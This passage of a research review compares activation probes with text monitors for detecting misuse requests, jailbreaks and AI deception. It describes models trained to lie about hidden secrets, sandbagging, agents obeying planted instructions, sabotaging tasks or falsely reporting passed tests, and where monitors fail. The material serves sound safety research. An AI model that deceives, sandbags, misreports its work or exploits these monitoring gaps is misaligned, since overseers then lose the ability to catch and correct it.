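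The loss of accuracy is clearest when the model and the data both change. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* studied CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, after developers adapted it to new kinds of images. A general-purpose SAE became less reliable the more the new images differed from ImageNet's everyday photographs. Its reconstructions got worse, its latents distinguished less well between classes, and classifiers that relied on it lost accuracy. Training a new SAE on the adapted model recovered much of the loss. An operator therefore has to train a new SAE, and a new probe on it, after each substantial change, whereas a linear probe needs only new labeled examples.

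## Do activation probes beat text monitors at spotting misuse?

Few of the comparisons between linear probes and SAE probes included a monitor that reads the text. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the evidence is in the conversation, so a capable text monitor could in principle catch whatever a probe catches. The main argument for a probe is then its low cost. An operator needs to know how accurate each kind of monitor is for what it costs to run, and how much of that accuracy remains when users write differently from the training data.

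### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues published the fullest comparison in January 2026. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker's request can look a lot like a security engineer's, and both look like ordinary programming, so it is hard to catch attackers' requests without blocking legitimate ones.

The probes used activations from one middle layer of the model. Only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the training mixture were multi-turn attacks. The test data included very long prompts, traffic from a second Google product, multi-turn attacks that begin innocently and turn malicious, short attacks with known jailbreaks applied, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A rewritten attack counted only if an automated rater judged that the chatbot's answer was still harmful.

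The text monitors were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, each with a prompt asking for a verdict. The researchers tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. They did not include a text monitor fine-tuned for the task, which might have done better.

Most of the work on the probes went into handling long prompts. An attention probe's weights have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Suppose the probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones carry about 95% of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they carry about 2%. The researchers' main remedy was to average within short windows and keep the highest result:

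score = max over t of (Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at token t

Here v_j is the probe's score for token j and a_j is the weight it gives that token. A harmful passage is now weighted only against nearby tokens. The researchers call this a rolling attention probe, and it combines ten separately learned sets of weights. They also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

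The table gives error rates in percent for nine of the detectors. The last column is a weighted average over all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
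| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
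| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

Longer prompts hurt performance the most. The averaging linear probe missed almost every long attack, and the ordinary attention probe missed 88% of them. Flash Lite, a text monitor, also missed more than half. One probe design that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 sets of weights missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling probe uses windows as a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum.

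Training on long prompts also worked, but it multiplied the training cost by 22, mostly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in memory. The AlphaEvolve probe had nearly the same weighted error after training only on short prompts. However, the search that produced it used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so its design was selected partly for its performance on them.

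The better probes missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did, which isn't surprising, since the training data contained only 41 such attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5% of them, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The four detectors with the lowest weighted error missed roughly a fifth to a third of the rewritten attacks. The researchers add that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

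The ordinary attention probe's performance depended heavily on the test. It was among the best designs on nine public datasets where training and test data came from the same source, with an AUC about three points higher than logistic regression's, but it was nearly useless on long attacks.

### How much the ranking can bear

The paper's main results suggest that the best probes came close to the two stronger text monitors and beat the weakest one. One probe, a variant of the rolling design, had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The paper's text reports that this variant outperformed every language model, but these figures don't support that.

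The ranking also depends on how much weight missed attacks get. Kramár and colleagues first gave them a fifth of their final weight, then raised it because the chosen thresholds let too many attacks through. Under the first weighting, two rolling probes led with weighted errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, Pro followed at 0.94%, and Flash dropped behind them at 1.32%. The ranking changed partly because the researchers could reset a probe's threshold to suit the new weights. The Gemini monitors returned only a verdict, so their rates of missed attacks and false alarms stayed the same. A text monitor that returned a probability could be adjusted like a probe.

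Chance also affects the results, because training a probe starts from random weights and different starting points give noticeably different probes. The researchers trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. When they resampled these runs, the rolling probe beat the linear probes every time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. They describe their error bars as wide, and most of the error bars for probes and text monitors overlap.

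The probes' error bars measure how much the result would change with another 100 starting points. They leave out how much it would change with another test set, which the language models' error bars do measure. This omission matters because some of the test sets are small. The false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test probably had 61 conversations, and each false alarm adds 1.6 percentage points to the rate.

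A probe's design mattered much more than its starting point. Switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design cut the typical weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 starting points usually lowered it by about 0.3 percentage points. So there is strong evidence that these probes beat simple linear ones, but only weak evidence on whether they beat a good text monitor. Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language models.

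### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested for high-stakes conversations, a broader category than attacks. It covers any conversation whose text suggests that the outcome could do significant harm, such as a request for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using conversations written by GPT-4o. The first drafts relied too heavily on certain words, so the researchers generated situations first and then messages in varied styles, and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily.

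The tests used six outside collections with about 6,500 examples, including medical dialogues, multilingual attempts to provoke harmful answers, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labeled these, and people checked a sample. The text monitors were Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and some fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes.

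The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on the shifted data. They beat the one-billion-parameter text monitors and roughly matched the medium-sized ones, but did worse than the large prompted models and a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers consider neither figure good enough for a monitor that acts directly on users.

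Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers did not give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the experiment shows that a probe is easy to update, but not that it is easier to update than a text classifier.

The probes also made mistakes. One probe rated a harmless question about leaving through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether activations reveal anything that the text doesn't, or whether the probes' only advantage is saving money.

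### Probes that learn the form of a request

Wang and colleagues found a much more severe version of the problem seen in the probe that reacted to the word "emergency". They trained probes on the last token of the prompt in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two public collections. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then tested them on three collections not used in training.

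| Test collection | Type of prompt | Accuracy across models and training sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2 to 95.2 |
| HarmBench | Malicious | 0.0 to 30.5 |
| AdvBench | Malicious | 0.4 to 43.4 |

Larger models did not help. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts after training on ForbiddenQuestions.

A shift in scores relative to the threshold can't fully explain this collapse. A probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's malicious ones, so no threshold would have separated the two collections cleanly. A likely cause is that the malicious training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as dangerous would produce this pattern.

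The researchers' follow-up tests support this kind of explanation. After the rewriting that turned "bomb" into "bread", the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded those harmless prompts, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words.

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes don't detect harmfulness. They compare the probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, which was 84% to 100% accurate. But they tested that classifier only on data from the training sources, where almost any classifier does well. The experiment doesn't show that a text classifier trained on the same prompts would have done better than the probes on HarmBench, and one that counts words would probably have failed there too.

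Their result also seems to conflict with the near-perfect performance of the linear probe in DeepMind's 2025 study of harmful intent, probably because DeepMind's team had removed formatting cues from its training data. A text monitor fine-tuned on badly matched collections could make the same error as a probe. A prompted monitor avoids this error because it has no training examples to overfit, which may be one of its main advantages under distribution shift.

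### Asking the model before reading its activations

A monitor can combine a prompt with a probe, a method Tillman and Mossing (2025) call prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The two OpenAI researchers used activations from a version of GPT-4o. They appended a yes-or-no question to each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the combined text. The model has to gather the relevant information to answer the question, so that information should be concentrated at the last token.

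The researchers compared this method with an ordinary last-token probe, a probe on SAE latents, and the model's own yes-or-no answer. The SAE probe used the highest value of each of about 512,000 latents over the passage. The misuse data were 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. To test distribution shift, the researchers trained on English passages and tested on other languages, and trained on single messages and tested on multi-turn conversations.

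With few labeled examples, prompted probing was generally the best method. With many, the SAE probe roughly matched it, and both types of probe could beat the model's direct answer. The SAE probe generally beat the ordinary probe, but it used the whole passage, while the ordinary probe used one token. The researchers also compared the methods on two categories under two shifts, at equal accuracy on familiar data. Prompted probing matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four cases, while the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary probe in two. The test set had only 522 passages before the researchers split it by language or format, so small differences are weak evidence.

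Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that they put little effort into the prompts for their text baselines, did not let the model reason before answering, and fine-tuned no monitor. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes needed extra examples to beat prompting. They think this is because they optimized their prompts more carefully and their shift from synthetic to real data was larger.

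A newer paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), tests the idea on three families of open models under a stricter kind of shift, always leaving one whole dataset of malicious prompts out of training. Appending a classification question raised the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, by up to about four points. Comparisons between suffixes of equal length showed that asking for a classification was enough to improve the ranking, while naming what to look for helped only when the alarm threshold was strict. The gain persisted with attention probes and other designs that read many tokens.

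Prompted probing loses some of the efficiency that makes probes attractive, because the model has to process the question after the conversation. In the OpenAI setup, it also had to process the conversation again in a new format. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra computation when there are many categories, because the model can process the conversation once for all of them and then process only a short question for each.

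### Using a probe and a text monitor together

Operators can combine the two in a cascade, where the probe scores everything and a text monitor judges only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues tested, prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold trigger the alarm, and Gemini judges those in between. A probe combined with Gemini Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of prompts, although an appendix puts that figure at about 3%. The researchers picked the best points from the test results, which slightly favors the combination, and its error bars are as wide as the probe's.

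McKenzie and colleagues sent the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe and text monitor scores. With this method, a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters did as well judging 40% of the conversations as it did judging all of them. Even a text monitor weaker than the probe improved the result. The combination came close to the strongest text monitor's best performance with much less computation.

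In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested this arrangement on real traffic, using monitors that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using mostly synthetic conversations. They compared it with two text classifiers fine-tuned for the same purpose, one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size. They tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Each monitor was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

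The probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than the smaller text classifier's and almost as low as the larger one's. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked substantially better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's ranking of the same attacks agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, which suggests that the gain comes from the probe making different mistakes. However, the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data.

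Tillman and Mossing found no such gain when they added the model's yes-or-no answer to a prompted probe. Both signals came from the same model reading the same text, so they probably shared most of their errors. Adding a signal from a different model seems to help more than adding another from the same model.

The final Anthropic system uses the probe to screen all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The table compares it with three of the company's earlier designs: separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, one classifier that reads both together, and a small text classifier that screens exchanges for a larger one.

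| System | Compute, relative to the first (%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

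The saving in compute is large and well established. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the one in the row above, testers would still have found one or no serious vulnerabilities about half the time. The system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

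### Whether scores stay the same in deployment

A probe's score depends on the model's activations, which change slightly with how the operator runs the model. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, and many use 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers to save memory. Both change how the hardware rounds its results. Rounding can affect a text monitor's own computation too, but a probe is also affected by rounding differences between the activations it was trained on and those it monitors.

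Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested how often a probe's verdicts change with batch size and number format. He trained 768 probes on three open models with four to eight billion parameters, using one combination of these settings for each probe, and evaluated them under others. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations.

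Probes that read the model's reply were less stable, with 2.8% of verdicts changing, nearly always because the reply itself had changed. A rounding difference sometimes leads the model to choose a different word, which can change everything after it. In one common 16-bit format, runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the tokens matched. A text monitor would receive the same changed replies, so this instability is no reason to prefer a text monitor to a probe.

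Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because about as many verdicts flipped in one direction as in the other. An operator would notice them more, since a rate of 0.076% would produce 760 changed verdicts per million prompts, more than the 500 refusals per million in Anthropic's production system. That comparison probably overstates the problem, because only prompts very close to the threshold are at risk of flipping, and few ordinary prompts come close to a threshold set for rare attacks.

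Khatri tested the probes on movie-review sentiment and spam, not misuse, and each probe read a single token. Probes for long prompts often take the highest score over many thousands of tokens, which gives rounding more chances to push a score past the threshold. The experiment didn't test that case. The probes failed completely in another 16-bit format, because the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceeded the largest number the format can represent and most of the values the probes needed became NaN ("not a number").

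## Can activation probes catch deception that the text does not show?

A lie may leave no evidence in the conversation, unlike a request for help with a cyberattack. A model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one can write the same sentence as a model that is mistaken, and a monitor that reads only that sentence can't tell the two apart. A probe might, if the lying model's activations still represent the right answer.

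*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model states something false while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on the narrower category of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Both definitions depend on what the model believes. Researchers usually treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it toward a different answer.

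### Apollo Research's probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put short factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The words at those tokens don't depend on the instruction, so the probe has to learn what the instruction does to the activations. To score a new reply, the probe averages its scores for the reply's tokens.

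The researchers tested the probe on much more elaborate scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all replies, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' average scores. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The drop is surprising because averages vary less than single-token scores, so one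 would expect the corrected threshold to be lower and catch more replies. Short replies may explain it, since a five-word reply with a high score adds almost nothing to the pool of tokens but counts as one whole reply.

A probe trained on bare facts also has to work on other styles of writing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed when the style changed, falling to chance on the largest model. Probes trained on varied styles had average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. The activations had therefore already contained the information. Kumar also concludes that the larger models had seemed harder to probe only because the training data were too narrow.

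In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed the direction it found, trained another, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. This may help explain why a probe can pick the wrong direction, because when so many directions separate the training examples, the one that fits them best need not be the one that works elsewhere.

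Some research reviewed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a change of context as rotating and scaling the direction that represents truth. In that account, if the context rotates the direction by an angle θ and scales it by a factor s, the gap between true and false statements along the old probe is multiplied by s · cos θ. At 90 degrees the gap disappears, and beyond that lies score as more honest than truths. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports such inversions in tests of five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

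### Larger models, and a judge that reads their reasoning

Most early evidence on deception probes came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. Cooney and colleagues extended it to models with up to a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, then used 64 different system prompts (the operator's instructions to the model) to make it lie, and 64 others to keep it honest. They compared four detectors:

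- Apollo's probe, retrained for each model.
- Their own Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier, a method by Pacchiardi and colleagues from 2023. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.
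- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including any written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Apollo's probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
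| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

All four detectors did better on more capable models. The judge beat Apollo's probe on 28 of the 32 models in the full results. The probe did better on the other four, Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models. These models don't write out their reasoning before they answer, so the judge had little evidence besides the answer itself, which is when a probe ought to have the advantage.

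Three details weaken that conclusion. The judge counted a reply as a lie only when nearly certain, and nobody tuned that threshold. The judge also never saw the instruction to lie. The model had presumably read it before producing the probe's input activations, so the probe may have been detecting traces of the instruction. The unrelated-questions classifier, which needs only the model's output probabilities, did about as well as Apollo's probe on the four exceptions. When Cooney and colleagues gave that classifier activations instead of probabilities, its median accuracy across models fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

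### Models trained to lie

Safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and conceals it than about one that lies because its instructions tell it to. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. One type treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. In its written reasoning, it writes that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

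| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians. Apollo's probe still ranked lies above honest replies three times out of four, but it was nearly useless for flagging lies at the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary replies.

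The researchers then gave an ordinary Qwen model a system prompt describing the same gender secret, without further training. Apollo's probe also failed on these lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to have caused its drop.

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, the best of the four. But the researchers had discarded training examples in which the reasoning didn't mention the secret, which favors any detector that reads the reasoning. The experiment therefore covers secrets that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, and a text monitor that can read the reasoning is well suited to catching those. The harder case is a secret that appears in neither. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that, with the reasoning removed, probes could tell whether an answer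 given under pressure matched what the model had said it believed. This comes closer to testing the harder case, although the models had still reasoned in words before the researchers removed the reasoning.

### Detectors that have not seen this kind of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues that covers prompted and trained lies, had already found that Apollo's probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had near-chance accuracy in many settings. One possible reason is that the detectors had learned from lies that a researcher wrote or scripted.

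Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by collecting lies that models told of their own accord under pressure. Their 12 settings included flattery, false denials of ability, and invented explanations for an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors did transfer between similar settings. One trained to spot false claims of being unable to draw with text characters also worked on a model that deliberately played chess badly.

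These detectors were whole models rather than probes on activations, so probes are not the only detectors that transfer poorly between kinds of lie. The best alternative in the study was to prompt a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its own lies. This method used no labeled examples, so there were none to overfit.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a form of deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Deception probes failed on one of these models, Oak. The researchers later trained probes on examples in which a prompt tells a model to underperform, and used Llama 3.1 8B to produce them. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model whose honest attempts at math problems are often wrong, so its "honest" examples can resemble sandbagging by a stronger model. Using the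 suspect model would have been worse, because it might already have been sandbagging when asked to do its best.

### How much does access add?

A probe's score alone doesn't show that it found anything hidden. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95, a text monitor has 0.94, and a monitor that uses both has 0.945. The probe looks impressive, but nearly everything it detected was also in the text. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim therefore proposed in 2025 to measure the black-to-white boost:

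boost = performance with text and internal access − performance with text alone

The subtraction removes what a good reader could have found in the transcript only if the text monitor is strong. A weak monitor misses some of that evidence, so the difference can overstate what the probe adds. The result also depends on the scenarios. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that both this proposal and Apollo's study used the insider-trading scenario, in which the model is playing a character.

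A probe can score highly without detecting hidden knowledge. In *AgentDecept* (2026), probes for false reports by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) had an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. The researchers got the activations by running a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on those transcripts, so the probes had no information from Gemini beyond the text.

The closest thing to a large test of the boost is Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors. In one track, detectors could use only the conversation, further questions to the suspect model, and a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the suspect's internals. EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its text method had the judge answer the question itself, rewrite the suspect's reply as a list of plain claims, and decide whether any were false. The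 table gives its final AUCs.

| Test set | Suspect model | Text track | Internal-access track | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.011 |
| Iris | Qwen 3.5 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.025 |
| Iris | Gemma 3 | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.027 |
| Notus | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.923 | 0.905 | −0.018 |
| Notus | Qwen 3.5 | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.060 |
| Notus | Gemma 3 | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.012 |

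The average gain was about 0.02, and SAIN Groningen, the team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day, gained about the same. Little of EleutherAI's gain came from activations. It mainly added a step that showed the suspect model its own conversation, asked whether the reply was honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The organizers classed this as internal access, but a black-box predictor can use output probabilities too. EleutherAI used its linear probe only on tool-use transcripts where the judge had found no claim to check. The organizers' probes, used alone, averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.76 for their simple judge.

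The judge succeeded partly because it knew the facts, and EleutherAI doubts that this will last. If the suspect model knows more than its judge, the judge can't check the model's claims. Access to activations would matter most in that situation, which the contest did not include.

### Alarms on agents

An operator has to decide at each step whether to stop an agent. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) compared each of four activation alarms with a monitor that had only the visible text. The alarms detect high-stakes requests, upcoming refusals, agents about to obey instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output, and agents about to fail a browser task. None detects deception, but the audit measures the same kind of boost over text alone, and does so at a usable threshold.

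| Target | AUC, text | AUC, text and activations | Caught at the 5% threshold, text | Caught at the 5% threshold, text and activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes request | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Upcoming refusal | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| Browser task failure | 0.850 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The gains on the first two targets are substantial, though the text monitor for high-stakes requests used only lexical features, a weak baseline. On the planted instructions, activations didn't help. The alarm with the best AUC on that task, 0.922, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao set thresholds to allow false alarms on 10% of tasks, but they produced false alarms on 19% to 20% because the test tasks differed from the ones used to set the thresholds.

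If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and the agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The operator also needs enough harmless tasks to set the alarm threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among m harmless tasks, the chance that it still gives a false-alarm rate above 5% is 0.95^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. Gao had 23 harmless tasks for the browser agent, so he set no threshold.

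Gao also proves that an ideal text monitor with access to everything the agent reads could never do worse than a probe, since the agent computes its activations from that input. A gain in AUC from using a probe therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding something.

In the deception studies on agents, probes also rank transcripts well but miss many deceptive ones when few false alarms are allowed. The *AgentDecept* probe for false reports had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

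*Telling FIBS* reports the most favorable result for probes so far. It trained probes on up to 152,980 examples of falsehoods and tested them on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor running Kimi K3, a large open model. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the lead was 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes and monitors were much closer in AUC, and the probes led on only two of the three largest models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to activations, because the probes were trained on a very large set of falsehoods, while the monitor ran a general-purpose model.

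### When nobody knows whether the model is lying

All of these scores depend on labels that mark each reply as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have labels they can trust, and that this holds the field back more than detector design does.

One of their examples comes from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset. The prompt asks a question about viruses and adds that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. The dataset counts a wrong answer as deception if the model can normally answer the question. Gemma 3 27B gave wrong answers but often explained that they were deliberate, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. It seems to have been trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with a single letter.

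Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it held to this so firmly that they think it is better described as mistaken about its identity than as lying. In many scenarios from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, Gemini was instead playing a role, which it nearly always dropped when told it could. It is unclear whether false statements made while role-playing count as lies, and a probe for deceptive intent might be right not to flag them.

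Other researchers have tried to measure how many labels are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 re-check their labels, and about a quarter changed. Cooney and colleagues re-checked part of Liars' Bench with a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions, which disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If all those disagreements were labeling errors, a perfect detector would match 66% of the lie labels and 87% of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77, so a score of 0.77 on such data would not distinguish a mediocre probe from a perfect one.

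Written reasoning gives clearer labels, but only for deception that the model puts into words. A detector that passes such a test may have learned to recognize talk of deceiving. Training a model to lie may not produce real lies to test on either, because the model may learn only a reflex. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". To prove that a trained model is lying, a researcher needs a method that reveals what it believes, which is already a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues note that this restricts the test cases to lies that at least one existing method can catch.

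Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think deception may be easier to label in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its claims. If an agent reports that its tests passed but the log shows that it never ran them, the report is false whatever the agent believed. But a text monitor with access to the log can catch that too. Probes are therefore least needed for the deception that is easiest to label, and researchers have almost no confirmed examples of deception that might be detectable only with a probe.

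## Do internal states predict wrong answers better than the model's own confidence?

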